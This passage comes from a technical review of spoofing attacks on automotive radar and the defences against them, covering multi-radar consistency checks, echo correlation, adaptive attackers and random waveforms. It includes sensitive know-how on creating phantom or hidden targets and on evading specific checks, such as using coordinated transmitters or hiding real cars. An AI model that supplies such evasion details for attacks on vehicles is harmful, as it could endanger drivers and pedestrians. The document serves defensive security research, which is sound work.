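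Averaging over n frames divides the random error by √n. The last column of the table gives the number of frames needed to catch 95% of false targets with the same threshold, at 20 frames a second. The 3.5 m baseline is for two cars in neighbouring lanes whose relative position is known exactly.

| Baseline | Distance to spoofer | Distance to false target | Disagreement | Standard deviation, one frame | Frames needed |
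|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 20 m | 10 m | 0.75 m | 0.25 m | 3 (0.15 s) |
| 1.5 m | 20 m | 40 m | 1.5 m | 0.99 m | 10 (0.5 s) |
| 1.5 m | 40 m | 60 m | 0.75 m | 1.48 m | 85 (4.3 s) |
| 3.5 m | 20 m | 40 m | 3.5 m | 0.99 m | 2 (0.1 s) |
| 3.5 m | 40 m | 60 m | 1.75 m | 1.48 m | 16 (0.8 s) |

The check works best against a false target that appears closer than the spoofer, because an angle error causes a smaller position error at short range. This is useful because a car brakes hardest for an obstacle just ahead. If the spoofer is 40 m away and makes the false target appear farther than that, the bumper is too short to space the radars widely enough for the check to detect it quickly.

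Military radar networks can often detect false targets from ranges alone, without measuring angles. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes networks in which the ranges that several radars measure to a false target fit no possible position. On a car, the radars are so close together that the ranges fit almost any position along the line. With three radars spread over 1.5 m, moving a source from 20 m to 40 m changes the middle radar's range relative to the outer two by only 7 mm, about a twentieth of the example radar's range cell.

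Comparing Doppler velocities between radars has the same problem. Calatrava and colleagues cite a system with one transmitter and three receivers that tests whether a target's Doppler frequency varies between receivers as it should. If a car 40 m away drives straight at one radar at 10 m/s, a second radar 1.5 m to the side measures a velocity less than 0.01 m/s lower, which is a small fraction of one velocity cell.

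### Matching the detections

To expose a disagreement among several radars, the software has to work out which detections belong together and then test whether their positions agree. Pooling the detections, as General Motors' system does, is not enough on its own.

1. **Align the clocks.** Two radars that each produce a frame every 50 ms can be up to 25 ms out of step. A vehicle crossing at 50 km/h moves 35 cm in that time. The software shifts the detections to a common moment, using Doppler velocity for the movement towards the car and the track's estimate for sideways movement.
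2. **Convert the coordinates.** It rotates each measured direction by the radar's mounting angle and adds the radar's position on the car.
3. **Pair the detections.** Range and Doppler velocity are good measurements to pair on, because one spoofer can give both radars nearly the same values. If the software paired on position with a narrow limit, the false target would become two unpaired detections and never reach the test.
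4. **Test the difference.** Let d be the difference between the two positions, and P₁ and P₂ the covariances of their errors. The score is z = dᵀ(P₁ + P₂)⁻¹d, the same kind of score that a tracker uses for its prediction errors.
5. **Decide what to do with detections that only one radar reports.**

The 1.5 m disagreement at 40 m gives a z of 2.3 in one frame, a value that 32% of genuine targets exceed. The average position difference over ten frames gives a z of about 23, above the tracker's 1% threshold of 9.2.

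Pairing gets harder as the street gets more crowded. *Co-Designing Statistical MIMO Radar and In-band Full-Duplex Multi-User MIMO Communications* (2024) lists ambiguous association among the difficulties specific to radars with separated antennas and several targets. For example, two pedestrians walking side by side can have the same range and velocity. The software then has to score both possible pairings and keep the one with the lower total score.

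The fifth step may matter most on a car. Radars on the same vehicle can use different frequencies or transmit at different times to avoid interference. A spoofer that generates chirps for one radar may therefore produce no target in another, though a repeater that covers both bands returns both signals.

As with a target that disappears, a missing detection is good evidence of an attack only if the target is strong. If the first radar reports a genuine car at 50 m, the second has only a 0.3% chance of missing it in a given frame. For the pedestrian at 100 m, the chance is 72%, and the probability of an unbroken run of misses falls to 1% only after about 14 frames, or 0.7 seconds. Requiring both radars to detect the pedestrian in the same frame would lower the chance of detection from 28% to 8%.

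### Echoes that differ between sites

Radars can also detect a spoofer by comparing the signals they receive. A large object has many reflecting points, whose echoes reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others. Receivers far enough apart therefore get unrelated amplitudes and phases from a real target. *Signal Fusion-Based Algorithms to Discriminate Between Radar Targets and Deception Jamming* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) uses this property to tell real echoes from copied signals. In its model, copied signals are fully correlated between receivers, while the correlation of real echoes changes with the spacing of the viewing angles. The test works however the jammer modulates its signal, and it can run in series with a comparison of positions.

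*Cooperative Anti-Deception Jamming in a Distributed Multiple-Radar System under Registration Errors* applies the idea to a simulated network of two transmitters and five receivers spread over 1 km. Four aircraft fly about 42 km away, and two of them carry jammers that each create eight false targets. Every target has ten signal paths, one for each pair of transmitter and receiver, which give a list x of ten complex amplitudes. The correlation between targets i and j is, in its usual form,

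ρ = |xᵢᴴxⱼ| / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖).

All the false targets from one jammer travel the same paths, so their lists are nearly proportional and ρ is close to 1. The method classifies a target as false if it has a ρ above 0.5 with more than two other targets.

In 100,000 trials for each setting, the method kept over 95% of real aircraft and accepted fewer than 0.9% of false ones. The simulation included errors in the radars' positions, which make the software look for a target in the wrong range cell. With position errors of up to 50 m, the search area grew to as many as nine cells. An older method accepted more than 70% of false targets under these conditions, because it mixed noise from the wrong cells into the copied signals and destroyed their correlation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination of Active False Targets Based on Hermitian Distance*, found a similar weakness in another method,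 which needs the jammer's exact location and performs much worse when that location is slightly wrong.

The same physics applies to radars on cars. With one transmitter and several receivers, echoes from an object of width W at range R become uncorrelated when the receivers are about λR/W apart, where λ is the wavelength. For a 30 m aircraft at 42 km and the simulation's 10 cm wavelength, that spacing is 140 m. At a range of 40 m and a wavelength of 3.9 mm, it is 9 cm for a car 1.8 m wide and 31 cm for a pedestrian half a metre wide. Radars 1.5 m apart on a bumper are therefore far enough apart to receive uncorrelated echoes from either.

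The counting rule works poorly for cars because it needs several false targets from one jammer, and an attacker who wants a car to brake needs only one. A car could instead compare how the strength of a single target varies over time at two radars. For a real object, the two sequences should fluctuate independently, while any fluctuation in a spoofer's output appears in both. Over 20 independent frames, two unrelated sequences would have a correlation above 0.5 only about 1% of the time. But a steady transmitter has no fluctuation to compare, and a real car ahead at constant speed may present the same side for so long that 20 frames contain far fewer than 20 independent values.

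Reflections from the road and nearby vehicles are another difficulty because they could decorrelate the jammer's signals, which would make a false target look more like a real one. The study warns that multipath or occlusion could have this effect, but its simulated aircraft were in open sky with no fading.

### Several beams from one radar

In *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar*, Kapoor, Vora and Kang (2018) look for disagreement among several beams of a single radar. They report that in simulated cruise control their method significantly outperformed three baselines in attack detection and distance accuracy. Kapoor's master's thesis, *A Spatio-Temporal Approach to Mitigate Automotive Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2017), describes in detail what appears to be the same design.

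The radar divides its antennas into groups, and each group forms a beam with its own frequency and direction. The software sorts the beams at random into "buckets", each of which works as a separate sensor. In every time interval, one beam in each bucket stays silent while the others keep measuring. If a signal arrives at the silent beam's frequency, someone else must be transmitting it. The software lowers the bucket's confidence score for each suspicious frequency and calculates the distance from the bucket's remaining beams. It then discards buckets with low confidence and chooses the distance with the tightest bounds from the rest.

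Kapoor compared this with PyCRA, which silences the whole radar at random moments, and with a method by Dutta and colleagues that adds a prediction of the true distance during an attack. The simulated attacks falsified the measured distance to the car ahead for 15 or 40 seconds.

| Method | Share of short attack flagged | Share of long attack flagged | Distance error, no attack | Error, short attack | Error, long attack |
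|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several beams | 100% | 96% | 4.0 m | 4.4 m | 5.3 m |
| Dutta and colleagues | 63% | 85% | 19.4 m | 21.3 m | 21.2 m |
| PyCRA | 63% | 85% | 19.0 m | 23.0 m | 22.2 m |
| No defence | — | — | 4.1 m | 10.8 m | 16.5 m |

The two older defences were off by about 19 m before any attack, and under attack they did worse than no defence, so beating them proves little. The undefended radar is a more useful comparison. The long attack added 12.4 m to the undefended radar's error but only 1.3 m to the error with several beams. When the false distance varied like a sine wave, all three defences flagged 63% of the attack. Kapoor does not report how often the method raises false alarms.

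All the beams leave the car from the same place, so the method has no baseline and does not use the geometry of two radars. The beams may also point in similar directions. If eight antennas form four pairs at half-wavelength spacing, each pair's beam is about 60° wide, while a 3.5 m lane at 20 m spans only 10°. A transmitter on the car ahead would lie inside every beam. Kapoor acknowledges that the method fails if an attacker compromises every bucket. A simple repeater also passes the silence test, because it has nothing to return while a beam is off.

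### Calibration, coverage and occlusion

Averaging removes only errors that change from frame to frame. By the standard formula, receiver noise alone would give an eight-receiver array an angle error of about 0.13° for the pedestrian at 50 m. An error of a whole degree must come mostly from other causes, such as a slightly turned sensor, distortion by the bumper, or a reflection point that wanders across a large object. The first two stay the same from frame to frame.

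A constant one-degree misalignment between two radars moves their reported positions 0.7 m apart at 40 m. The ten-frame check has a threshold of 0.94 m, so with this misalignment it would reject 22% of genuine targets instead of 0.3%. Averaging over more frames increases these rejections. With 20 frames, the threshold falls to 0.66 m and the check would reject 56% of genuine targets.

The car can measure the misalignment in ordinary traffic. A misaligned radar shifts every object by the same angle at every distance, while a spoofer affects only its own false target. The car can therefore average the angular disagreement over many parked cars and signposts and use the result as the correction.

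Both radars must also cover the target. Suppose two corner radars point 45° outwards and each covers 60° to either side of its axis. Their coverage overlaps only within 15° of straight ahead. A pedestrian on the kerb, 15 m ahead and 5 m to the side, is at 18° and appears to only one of them. The effective baseline also shrinks for targets off to the side, because only the component across the line of sight counts. At 60° from straight ahead, a 1.5 m baseline has an effective length of 0.75 m.

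An obstacle can hide a genuine target from one radar even inside the overlap. The formula for the spoofer also gives the size of this zone if the edge of the obstacle takes the spoofer's place. If the far corner of a parked van is 15 m ahead and a pedestrian steps out 5 m beyond it, the strip that only one radar can see clearly is 1.5 × 5/15 = 0.5 m wide. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s crosses it in a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m. A system that waited for both radars would lose that distance. The missing-detection step should therefore ignore the second radar whenever an obstacle may block its view.

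### Several coordinated spoofers

An attacker with one transmitter for each radar can make the radars agree on a false target. Each transmitter must be on the line from its radar to the planned position of that target. If two radars are 1.5 m apart and the false target is 40 m away, the lines are 0.75 m apart at 20 m, so both transmitters would fit on the back of one car. If the radars use different chirps, each transmitter can imitate one of them. Otherwise, each transmitter needs a beam narrow enough to reach its own radar and miss the other, which is 4.3° away as seen from the car. Such a beam requires an antenna at least 5 cm wide.

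The transmitters don't have to be placed very accurately. An error in one transmitter's position grows by a factor of (D + s)/D at the false target, or two in this example. The position error would have to exceed 0.47 m before the average disagreement passed the ten-frame threshold. A device that controls the apparent angle at each radar could create the same false target from a single place.

Researchers who study attacks on military radar networks treat position errors as their main practical problem. *Error-Constrained Entropy-Minimizing Strategies for Multi-UAV Deception Against Networked Radars* (Ban, Pan and colleagues, 2025) models a swarm of drones that deceives several radars at once. The radars convert each other's measurements into their own coordinates and discard any pair of measurements that are too far apart. Errors in the drones' positions and in the assumed positions of the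 radars scatter the false targets, so some pairs fail this test. Ban and colleagues propose adding extra false echoes around each planned position and flying the drones in regular polygons. In simulation, this halved their measure of inconsistency.

One response that Calatrava and colleagues describe is to add passive radars, which only receive, and let the stations share their data. A passive receiver emits nothing that would reveal its position to the attacker. On a mass-produced car, that position would be hard to hide, because an attacker can buy the same model and find the receivers.

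### Vehicles that share their detections

Vehicles that exchange radar data have much longer baselines, but their relative positions are less certain. Suppose two cars in neighbouring lanes are 3.5 m apart and each has a sideways position error with a standard deviation of 1 m. For the spoofer at 20 m and the false target at 40 m, the 3.5 m disagreement is only 2.0 standard deviations in one frame, compared with 1.5 for two radars on one bumper. Satellite positioning errors also change slowly, so averaging for a second hardly reduces them. The cars could improve their alignment by matching parked vehicles that both detect.

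Comparing raw signals between cars would need even better alignment. If one car transmits and the other receives, the aircraft study's formula gives a search area of 29 cells for position errors of 1 m and range cells of 15 cm. In traffic, many of those cells contain real echoes from other objects.

A view from the opposite direction is more useful. If a false car appears 40 m ahead and an oncoming vehicle is 80 m away, a real car at that position would be 40 m in front of the oncoming vehicle, and its radar should detect the car in nearly every frame. A report that the road there is empty would be strong evidence that the car is false, even if either vehicle's position were off by 1 m. The vehicles' messages need accurate timestamps, just as radar frames do.

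A dishonest vehicle can abuse such a system by confirming a false target or by reporting an empty road where a pedestrian is standing. Digital signatures do not prevent this because they authenticate only the sender, not the measurement. Voting can help, but Kapoor cites earlier work showing that it fails once attackers control more than half of the sensors. Outvoting one dishonest vehicle also requires at least two honest ones with a view of the same place, which a quiet road may not have.

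A safer rule would let other vehicles' reports raise the confidence in a target but never delete one that the car's own radar detects. That protects the pedestrian, but it also prevents uncompromised vehicles nearby from removing a false car. Ban and colleagues mention an intermediate approach by Yang, a fusion algorithm that gives less weight to suspect data. The algorithm would have to distinguish a falsified report from an unusual but correct one. For example, if only one vehicle can detect a child behind a parked van, its report will disagree with all the others.

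## Attackers who know the checks

Most of the defences described so far have been tested only against attackers who ignored them. But an attacker who can buy the same model of car can find out which checks it runs and look for a signal that passes them.

### What a fair test requires

An adaptive attacker knows the network, the checks and their thresholds, but not the random values that the radar draws as it runs, such as Intel's power pattern. This attacker looks for the signal w that solves

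max over w in H of E[ J(f(R(w))) ], subject to P(cᵢ(R(w)) ≤ γᵢ for all i) ≥ 1 − q.

R is the radar's processing, including noise and relative phases the attacker cannot predict. The network is f, and J measures the harm its output causes, for example how hard the car brakes. Each cᵢ is the score of one check, γᵢ is its threshold, and q is the risk of discovery the attacker accepts. H contains every signal real equipment could send. That equipment has limited power, transmits only from its antenna's position, and cannot return a copy of a chirp before the chirp arrives.

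An experiment makes the attacker too strong if it allows any change to stored data, and too weak if it leaves the consistency constraint out of the attack. The experimenter also has to test the network and the checks on the same signal. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues) reports that earlier transmitted attacks changed the radar's raw measurements but did not effectively fool a neural detector. A false target could therefore pass every consistency check without the network detecting it as a car.

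The number of trials matters too. If a defence stops 15 attacks out of 15, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

No published radar experiment appears to meet all these conditions. The closest worked example uses cameras. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two networks on the same road image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. For each network they calculate the share of its detections that match a detection by the other, and combine the two shares into a consistency score:

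C = 2 C_box C_outline / (C_box + C_outline).

If one network reports ten objects, the other reports eight, and six match, C is 0.67. The attacker uses PGD to change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. In the adaptive version, the attacker's objective also includes a term, weighted by β, that rewards similar outputs from the two networks.

| Attack | Precision of boxes (out of 100) | Precision of outlines (out of 100) | Consistency score |
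|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the box network | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On both networks | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both networks and the check | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Attackers who included the check in their attack raised the consistency score of attacked images by half and did almost as much damage, but they did not defeat the defence. With β at 0.995, a random clean image still had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random attacked one. That chance was 99.9% for the best pairs of networks against attackers who ignored the check.

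If the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that falsely flags 1% of clean images catches 98% of attacks at an AUC of 99.9%, but only about half at 95%. Chen and colleagues' attack rewarded similarity between the networks' preliminary outputs, not the consistency score itself, so an attack that targets the score directly might evade detection more often.

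### False targets that move like cars

Komissarov and Wool ran 15 trials of their phantom emergency stop and 15 of a phantom acceleration, in which the car ahead seems to pull away. In both attacks, the victim's measured range and velocity agreed with each other within the measurement error. But the two radios were connected by cables and operated at 1 GHz, and the attacker knew the victim's waveform in advance. The 28 MHz bandwidth made the range cells 5.4 m wide, 36 times as wide as the example radar's, so small mismatches would not have been visible.

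Vennam and colleagues attacked a commercial 24 GHz radar over the air, outdoors. Their device returns the radar's own signal, so it needs no synchronisation, and the device itself measures the waveform. At a fixed distance of 30 m, it changed the apparent range and velocity, first separately and then together. It also made a car at 35 m appear at 25, 15 and 5 m, with a stronger signal each time. The signal from a real object would strengthen by 34 dB as it moved from 35 m to 5 m. This is within the device's range, since each of its two stages can adjust the signal by about 30 dB.

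In their test with a moving car, the median error was 1.8% in distance and 2.7% in velocity, over more than 400 measurements. This was the most realistic of their tests, but the false target would have failed the range-rate check. The device added a constant 30 m to the distance and 2 m/s to the velocity. A constant distance offset doesn't change the range rate, so the measured velocity differed from the range rate by 2 m/s, three times the threshold of the half-second check on the example radar.

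A slower test, with the radar on a small robot, did produce consistent motion. The robot drove away from the device while its radar showed an object approaching at the same speed. Vennam and colleagues demonstrated consistent motion and consistent signal strength, but in separate tests.

The backscatter tag built by Lazaro and colleagues is a simpler device, with a radar cross-section comparable to a car's. It produced false targets on a 24 GHz radar, some with a Doppler shift of 1,000 Hz (6.25 m/s). Each measured map contains two false targets. Vennam and colleagues argue that such tags can be detected because switching the reflection on and off creates several equally spaced targets instead of one.

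None of these devices can choose the direction of its false target. The GhostRadar attack, which Xiao, Zhou and Yan present in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, can do so, but so far only in a simulator that traces the paths of radar signals. Its average errors were 0.45 m in distance and 2.67° in angle. At 40 m, that angle error moves the false target 1.9 m sideways. If an attacker made independent errors of this size at two radars, the positions measured by the two radars would usually differ by more than the ten-frame check's 0.94 m threshold.

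Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is in Control?*, came closest to real driving. They used stationary roadside transmitters to attack a Lincoln MKZ test car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. Their five scenarios are a stalled car, hard braking, an unintended lane change, and two attacks designed to cause a crash. With several transmitters, they could also make the vehicle ahead appear in the next lane. These attacks have the best evidence of an effect on driving, but Komissarov and Wool expect a simple range-rate check to defeat them.

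### Hidden and moved objects

*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack system that infers the victim radar's waveform from its transmissions and can then add, hide or move objects. In simulations of full-scale car radars, 90% of its false targets were within 1.09 m and 0.12 m/s of their intended range and velocity. The physical prototype worked at 1.5 GHz with range cells 6 m wide, and 90% of its false targets were within 9.67 m and 1.80 m/s.

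To hide a car, the attacker raises the noise around the car's echo until the CFAR threshold exceeds the echo. In an outdoor test, a car driving away at 9 m/s disappeared from the victim's detections as soon as the attack began, when the car was about 50 m away. In the simulations, hiding worked much better beyond about 25 m, where the attacker's signal became stronger than the target's echo.

An attacker can make a car appear to be somewhere else by combining both attacks, hiding its real echo and adding a false one elsewhere. Hiding the real echo removes one of the clues that can expose a drifting track. Hunt and colleagues used this method to make a departing car appear to approach the victim's radar, and they repeated the attack from a moving vehicle. A test of motion over time would have caught the stationary version, because the car's apparent velocity changed almost instantly from 9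 m/s away from the radar to 10 m/s towards it. An adaptive attacker would make this change gradually.

An attacker can hide an object from radar without a transmitter. *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, by Akinwale, Gao and colleagues, describes an intruder who carries metal reflectors that cost less than $100 in total. The reflectors' echoes raise the CFAR detection threshold for the intruder and for each other. The attack hid people and robots from a radar guarding an area, both indoors and outdoors, but only under some radar settings.

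In a preliminary test, a walking person disappeared from the detections when a single metal plate moved with them. When Akinwale and colleagues replaced the plate's cells in the recorded data with neighbouring empty ones, the person reappeared, which shows that the plate's reflection caused the disappearance. The radar's range cells were 0.5 m wide, so a person filled only a few of them. On a car radar with 15 cm cells, the reflectors would have to sit much closer to the person's range, and nobody appears to have tested whether the attack still works there.

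TileMask attacks the network instead of the CFAR threshold. Zhu and colleagues attached two small metal-covered objects, disguised as car signs, to a vehicle. The objects changed the strength of the echoes from selected parts of the vehicle, and a neural detector that uses range-azimuth maps failed to detect it. In physical tests, the attack succeeded 93% of the time, including while the victim's car approached. Each object cost about $10.

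### Which checks the attacks have passed

In the table, "experiment" means that signals measured on real hardware had the property the check tests for, although the researchers did not run the check. "Argument" means that physics or the design of the check implies the attack would pass. "Untested" includes cases where the attack would probably fail. Filters for multipath ghosts have no column because they would accept almost any false target (see the section on ghosts).

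| Attack | Setting | Range rate | Signal strength | History over frames | Several radars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False car, Komissarov and Wool | Cable, 1 GHz | Experiment | Untested | Experiment | Untested |
| False car, Vennam and colleagues | Outdoors, 24 GHz | Experiment | Experiment | Experiment | Untested |
| Backscatter tag, Lazaro and colleagues | 24 GHz | Untested | Argument | Untested | Untested |
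| Target at a chosen angle, Xiao and colleagues | Simulation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Moved car, Hunt and colleagues | Outdoors, 1.5 GHz | Experiment | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Hidden car, Hunt and colleagues | Outdoors, 1.5 GHz | Argument | Argument | Untested | Untested |
| Hidden intruder, Akinwale and colleagues | Indoors and outdoors | Argument | Argument | Untested | Untested |
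| Car hidden from a network, Zhu and colleagues | Real car | Argument | Argument | Argument | Untested |

The last column lists no successes, and the researchers expect their attacks to have difficulty there. Vennam and colleagues concede that a second radar on another frequency band would not detect their false target. For the moved car, the signal grew stronger as the false car came closer, but Hunt and colleagues did not compare the increase with the fourth-power law.

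### Real objects and missing detections

Better thresholds cannot close two of the gaps in the table, one of which concerns passive objects. A metal corner reflector with 11 cm edges has a radar cross-section of about 16 dBsm at 77 GHz, the value Euro NCAP specifies for the rear of a car. Because the reflector is where the radar places it, it passes the range-rate check and the other checks. Its echo follows the fourth-power law more closely than a car's does, it has a continuous history, and every radar places it at the same point.

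Size distinguishes the reflector from a car. A car 20 m away spreads over several range and angle cells and casts a radar shadow, while the reflector appears as a single point. A size check would catch this trick, but a distant pedestrian often appears as a single point too, so the check could apply only to objects that the network classifies as vehicles.

The other gap is that consistency checks miss hidden objects. A check accepts or rejects detections, so it has no input if the attacker removes the detection. A tracker may flag a strong target that vanishes, but not one that was hidden before it came into range, as TileMask's cars were.

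The range-Doppler map may still contain evidence of the attack. By the detection formula for the example radar, an attacker must raise the noise around the car at 50 m by 30 dB to cut its chance of detection from 99.7% to 10%. For the pedestrian at the same distance, 15 dB is enough. Software that monitors the CFAR threshold would easily find such a patch of raised noise. The patch would not prove an attack, because ordinary interference from other radars also raises the noise. But the vehicle carrying the radar could treat the area as unobserved instead of empty.

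Ordered-statistic CFAR helps against a few strong reflections. If the threshold depends on the 12th smallest of 16 reference cells, four very strong cells raise it by only about 4 dB, but a fifth would set the threshold. An attacker who fills the whole neighbourhood with noise affects all 16 cells, so this type of CFAR probably would not stop the attack by Hunt and colleagues. They tested only cell-averaging CFAR but expect the attack to work on other detectors too. TileMask does not raise the noise level, so a check for raised noise would miss it. It changes the strength of the car's echoes but leaves them in the map, so a conventional CFAR detector running beside the network might still report them.

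### Perturbations designed to survive radar processing

Small perturbations have been a weak threat to radar in practice, because delays, phase shifts and noise on the way to the receiver tend to destroy them. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, include those effects in the optimisation. Their attack chooses the perturbation δ that solves

max over δ of E[ L(f(T(x + δ)), y) ], with every entry of δ between −0.05 and 0.05,

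where T is a random combination of delay, phase rotation and noise. The target is a military radar whose network reads raw received samples and identifies the type of jamming. The attacker adds the perturbation to a jamming signal that already creates false targets, so that the network misidentifies the jamming.

In simulations with nine networks of different designs, perturbations computed on one network fooled other networks 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Shifting the signal by up to 30 samples or rotating its phase did not reduce the attack's success. The perturbation also left the jammer's false targets intact. After matched filtering, which concentrates each echo into a sharp peak, the height of the main peak was unchanged and the background noise had risen by 5.8 dB.

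This does not show that the perturbation would fool a car radar's network, because the network in the study reads the samples before matched filtering, while most automotive networks read a map produced by Fourier transforms. The 5.8 dB rise suggests that much of the perturbation's energy ends up as background noise after such processing. That noise could itself be harmful, since a 5.8 dB rise on the example radar would lower the chance of detecting the pedestrian at 50 m from 92% to about 72%.

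The simulation had no multipath or radio hardware, and each perturbation took 0.8 seconds to compute, during which the example radar produces 16 frames. Still, the study gives some idea of how physical constraints affect an attack. A standard attack that ignores them succeeded 93% of the time against the network used for the optimisation and 44% of the time against other networks. For the full method, these rates were 85% and 67%. The constraints made the attack transfer much better to other networks, so defenders cannot rely on them to weaken it.

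### Random waveforms, challenges and fingerprints

Defenders can also change the signal that the attacker has to imitate. If a radar picks its waveform at random, it can check echoes against the waveform it sent, but an attacker who transmits a prepared chirp doesn't know what a real echo should look like.

Komissarov and Wool suggest giving each chirp a random phase. The radar subtracts the phases it chose, which restores real echoes. A false target whose phase advances steadily spreads over all 128 velocity cells of the example radar, and its peak falls by about 21 dB. An attacker with enough transmit power can make up the loss, but the false target then appears as a streak across every velocity at one distance. Komissarov and Wool also discuss hopping between frequencies at random, which other researchers had tested only in simulation. Both methods need extra hardware, and random phases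 add errors.

Hunt and colleagues tested a simpler defence, which randomises the start time of each frame with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond. On the example radar, a 1-microsecond error moves a false target by 150 m, so the target would fall within the 60 m map in at most about 16% of frames, at a different distance each time. Randomisation prevented false detections, but the attacker noticed it and switched to a broader signal, covering about 1,000 m and 200 m/s, that still hid the real car. They also report that no commercial millimetre-wave radar supported random changes of chirp and frame timing when they wrote.

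In challenge-response authentication, the radar changes its waveform unpredictably, and the software rejects any echo that does not change in the same way. If the radar picks one of eight chirp slopes at random for each frame, an attacker who guesses the slope will be right in one frame in eight on average. A rule that requires a match in at least three of five frames would then accept the false target in 1.6% of five-frame windows.

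Sun and colleagues implemented challenge-response and radio-frequency fingerprinting on millimetre-wave hardware, and present both as reliable ways to detect their own attacks. Those attacks assume that the attacker knows the sweep bandwidth, the slope and the number of chirps in advance, and a random waveform removes that knowledge. A defence needs to detect these attacks, but doing so is little evidence that it would detect an attacker who returns whatever the radar sends.

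Such a repeater copies random phases, frequency hops and pauses automatically. Vennam and colleagues claim on this basis that their device resists frequency hopping, though they did not test this. They accept that a random slope for every chirp would defeat it. Their device moves a target by shifting the signal's frequency, and the distance a given shift adds depends on the slope. On the example radar, a shift that adds 20 m at the normal slope adds 25 m when the slope is a fifth lower and 16.7 m when it is a fifth higher. Varying the slope within these limits smears the false target over about 55 range cells, while a real object stays in one place once the radar has corrected for its own slope. This correction makes the radar's processing considerably more complex.

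A repeater that delays the signal instead adds the same distance at any slope, but a delay can only make a target seem farther away. Random slopes would therefore stop a repeater from placing a false target closer to the radar than itself, where it is most likely to cause hard braking. This protection would fail once attackers could measure a chirp's slope during the chirp, because they could then predict the rest of the linear sweep.

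Fingerprinting distinguishes transmitters by small imperfections, such as clock errors and amplifier distortion. If the attacker's clock differs from the radar's by one part in a million, a copied chirp at 77 GHz is off by 77 kHz, which changes the apparent velocity on the example radar by about 3.9 m/s. But the attacker can measure and correct this error, as Komissarov and Wool did in their experiment. Other imperfections are harder to remove. A repeater returns the victim's fingerprint with some distortion from the repeater's amplifier. The defence would have to detect that distortion in a weak signal, on a radar whose own imperfections change with temperature and age.

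### What remains possible after every check

Four values define a simple false target in one frame. The range-rate check fixes one of them, the velocity, once the attacker has chosen how the distance will change. The signal-strength test fixes another, the amplitude, to within several decibels. Limits on motion rule out accelerations that no car could achieve. These three checks make the attack harder to build, but the attacker can still fake any path that a real car could drive, including the most dangerous one, an emergency stop.

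Geometry restricts the attacker much more. With two radars 1.5 m apart, the ten-frame check and a single spoofer 20 m ahead, the radars' disagreement stays below the threshold on average only if the false target is between about 15 m and 29 m away. Without the check, the attacker could place it anywhere up to the radar's 60 m limit. If random slopes also stop the attacker from placing it nearer than the spoofer, only the range from 20 m to 29 m remains. A car that brakes for a target in that range is reacting to something no closer than a real vehicle.

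The check exposes the phantom emergency stop only if the victim has not already braked hard by the time the disagreement reaches the ten-frame threshold. If the attacker's car stays 60 m ahead while the false car brakes towards the victim, this takes 2.4 seconds from the start of the manoeuvre. The false car is then about 31 m away, closing at 24 m/s, and 1.3 seconds from an apparent collision.

An attacker can get around the geometric limit with two coordinated transmitters, one for each radar. This also requires only more engineering, though no one appears to have published a test of it against a pair of automotive radars. The limit doesn't apply to attacks that use passive objects or hide real targets. An attacker who finds it too difficult to fake cars can hide real ones instead, as the attacker in Hunt and colleagues' study did when the frame times became random.

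## Genuine weak targets lost to the defences

Every check that limits an attacker also discards some genuine targets, especially weak ones. At the same distance, a pedestrian's echo is 15 dB weaker than a car's, so a threshold that suits cars can reject many pedestrians.

### Errors grow as the echo weakens

Noise shifts the peak that an echo makes on the range-Doppler map, and it shifts a weak peak further than a strong one. For a steady echo, the standard deviation of the resulting error in range or velocity is at best about

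0.39 w/√SNR,

where w is the width of one cell and the SNR is not in decibels. Angle errors grow in the same way. The error triples when the SNR falls by a factor of nine, or 9.5 dB, which happens when an object moves 73% farther away.

A threshold set at three standard deviations for strong targets rejects 0.3% of them. For targets with errors three times as large, the same threshold is one standard deviation and rejects 32%. For pedestrians 15 dB weaker than the strong targets, it rejects 59%.

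Those rates apply when noise causes all of the error. Some errors don't depend on SNR, such as those that occur when the strongest reflection moves from one part of an object to another. The table's last three columns show the effect of changing how much of the strong target's error variance comes from noise.

| SNR relative to the strong target | Rejected if noise causes all of the variance | Half of it | 1% of it |
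|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 dB lower | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 6 dB lower | 13% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| 9.5 dB lower | 32% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 15 dB lower | 59% | 46% | 0.9% |

The example radar belongs in the last column. Noise alone causes an error of about 0.4 cm in a pedestrian's range at 50 m. At 100 m the error is about 3 cm, because the SNR is 12 dB lower and the shallower chirp needed at that distance doubles the width of the range cells. Both errors are well below the 10 cm total error assumed in the earlier calculations. The radar loses distant pedestrians mainly because of missed frames, which cause a fixed range-rate threshold to reject about 13% of pedestrians at 100 m. A radar with wider range cells or fewer antennas would have larger noise errors and lose more pedestrians.

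Missed frames also distort the signal-strength tests. The radar detects a faint target only when its fluctuating echo is strong, so the detections overstate its average strength. The excess is about 4 dB for the pedestrian at 100 m but only 0.4 dB at 50 m. The apparent RCS therefore falls as the pedestrian gets closer, which is the sign of a false target in General Motors' SNR-distance test. If that test uses only the frames with a detection, its ratio for a pedestrian at 100 m drops below the limit of 0.98 whenever the car approaches faster than about 62 km/h.

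### Confirmation and combined checks

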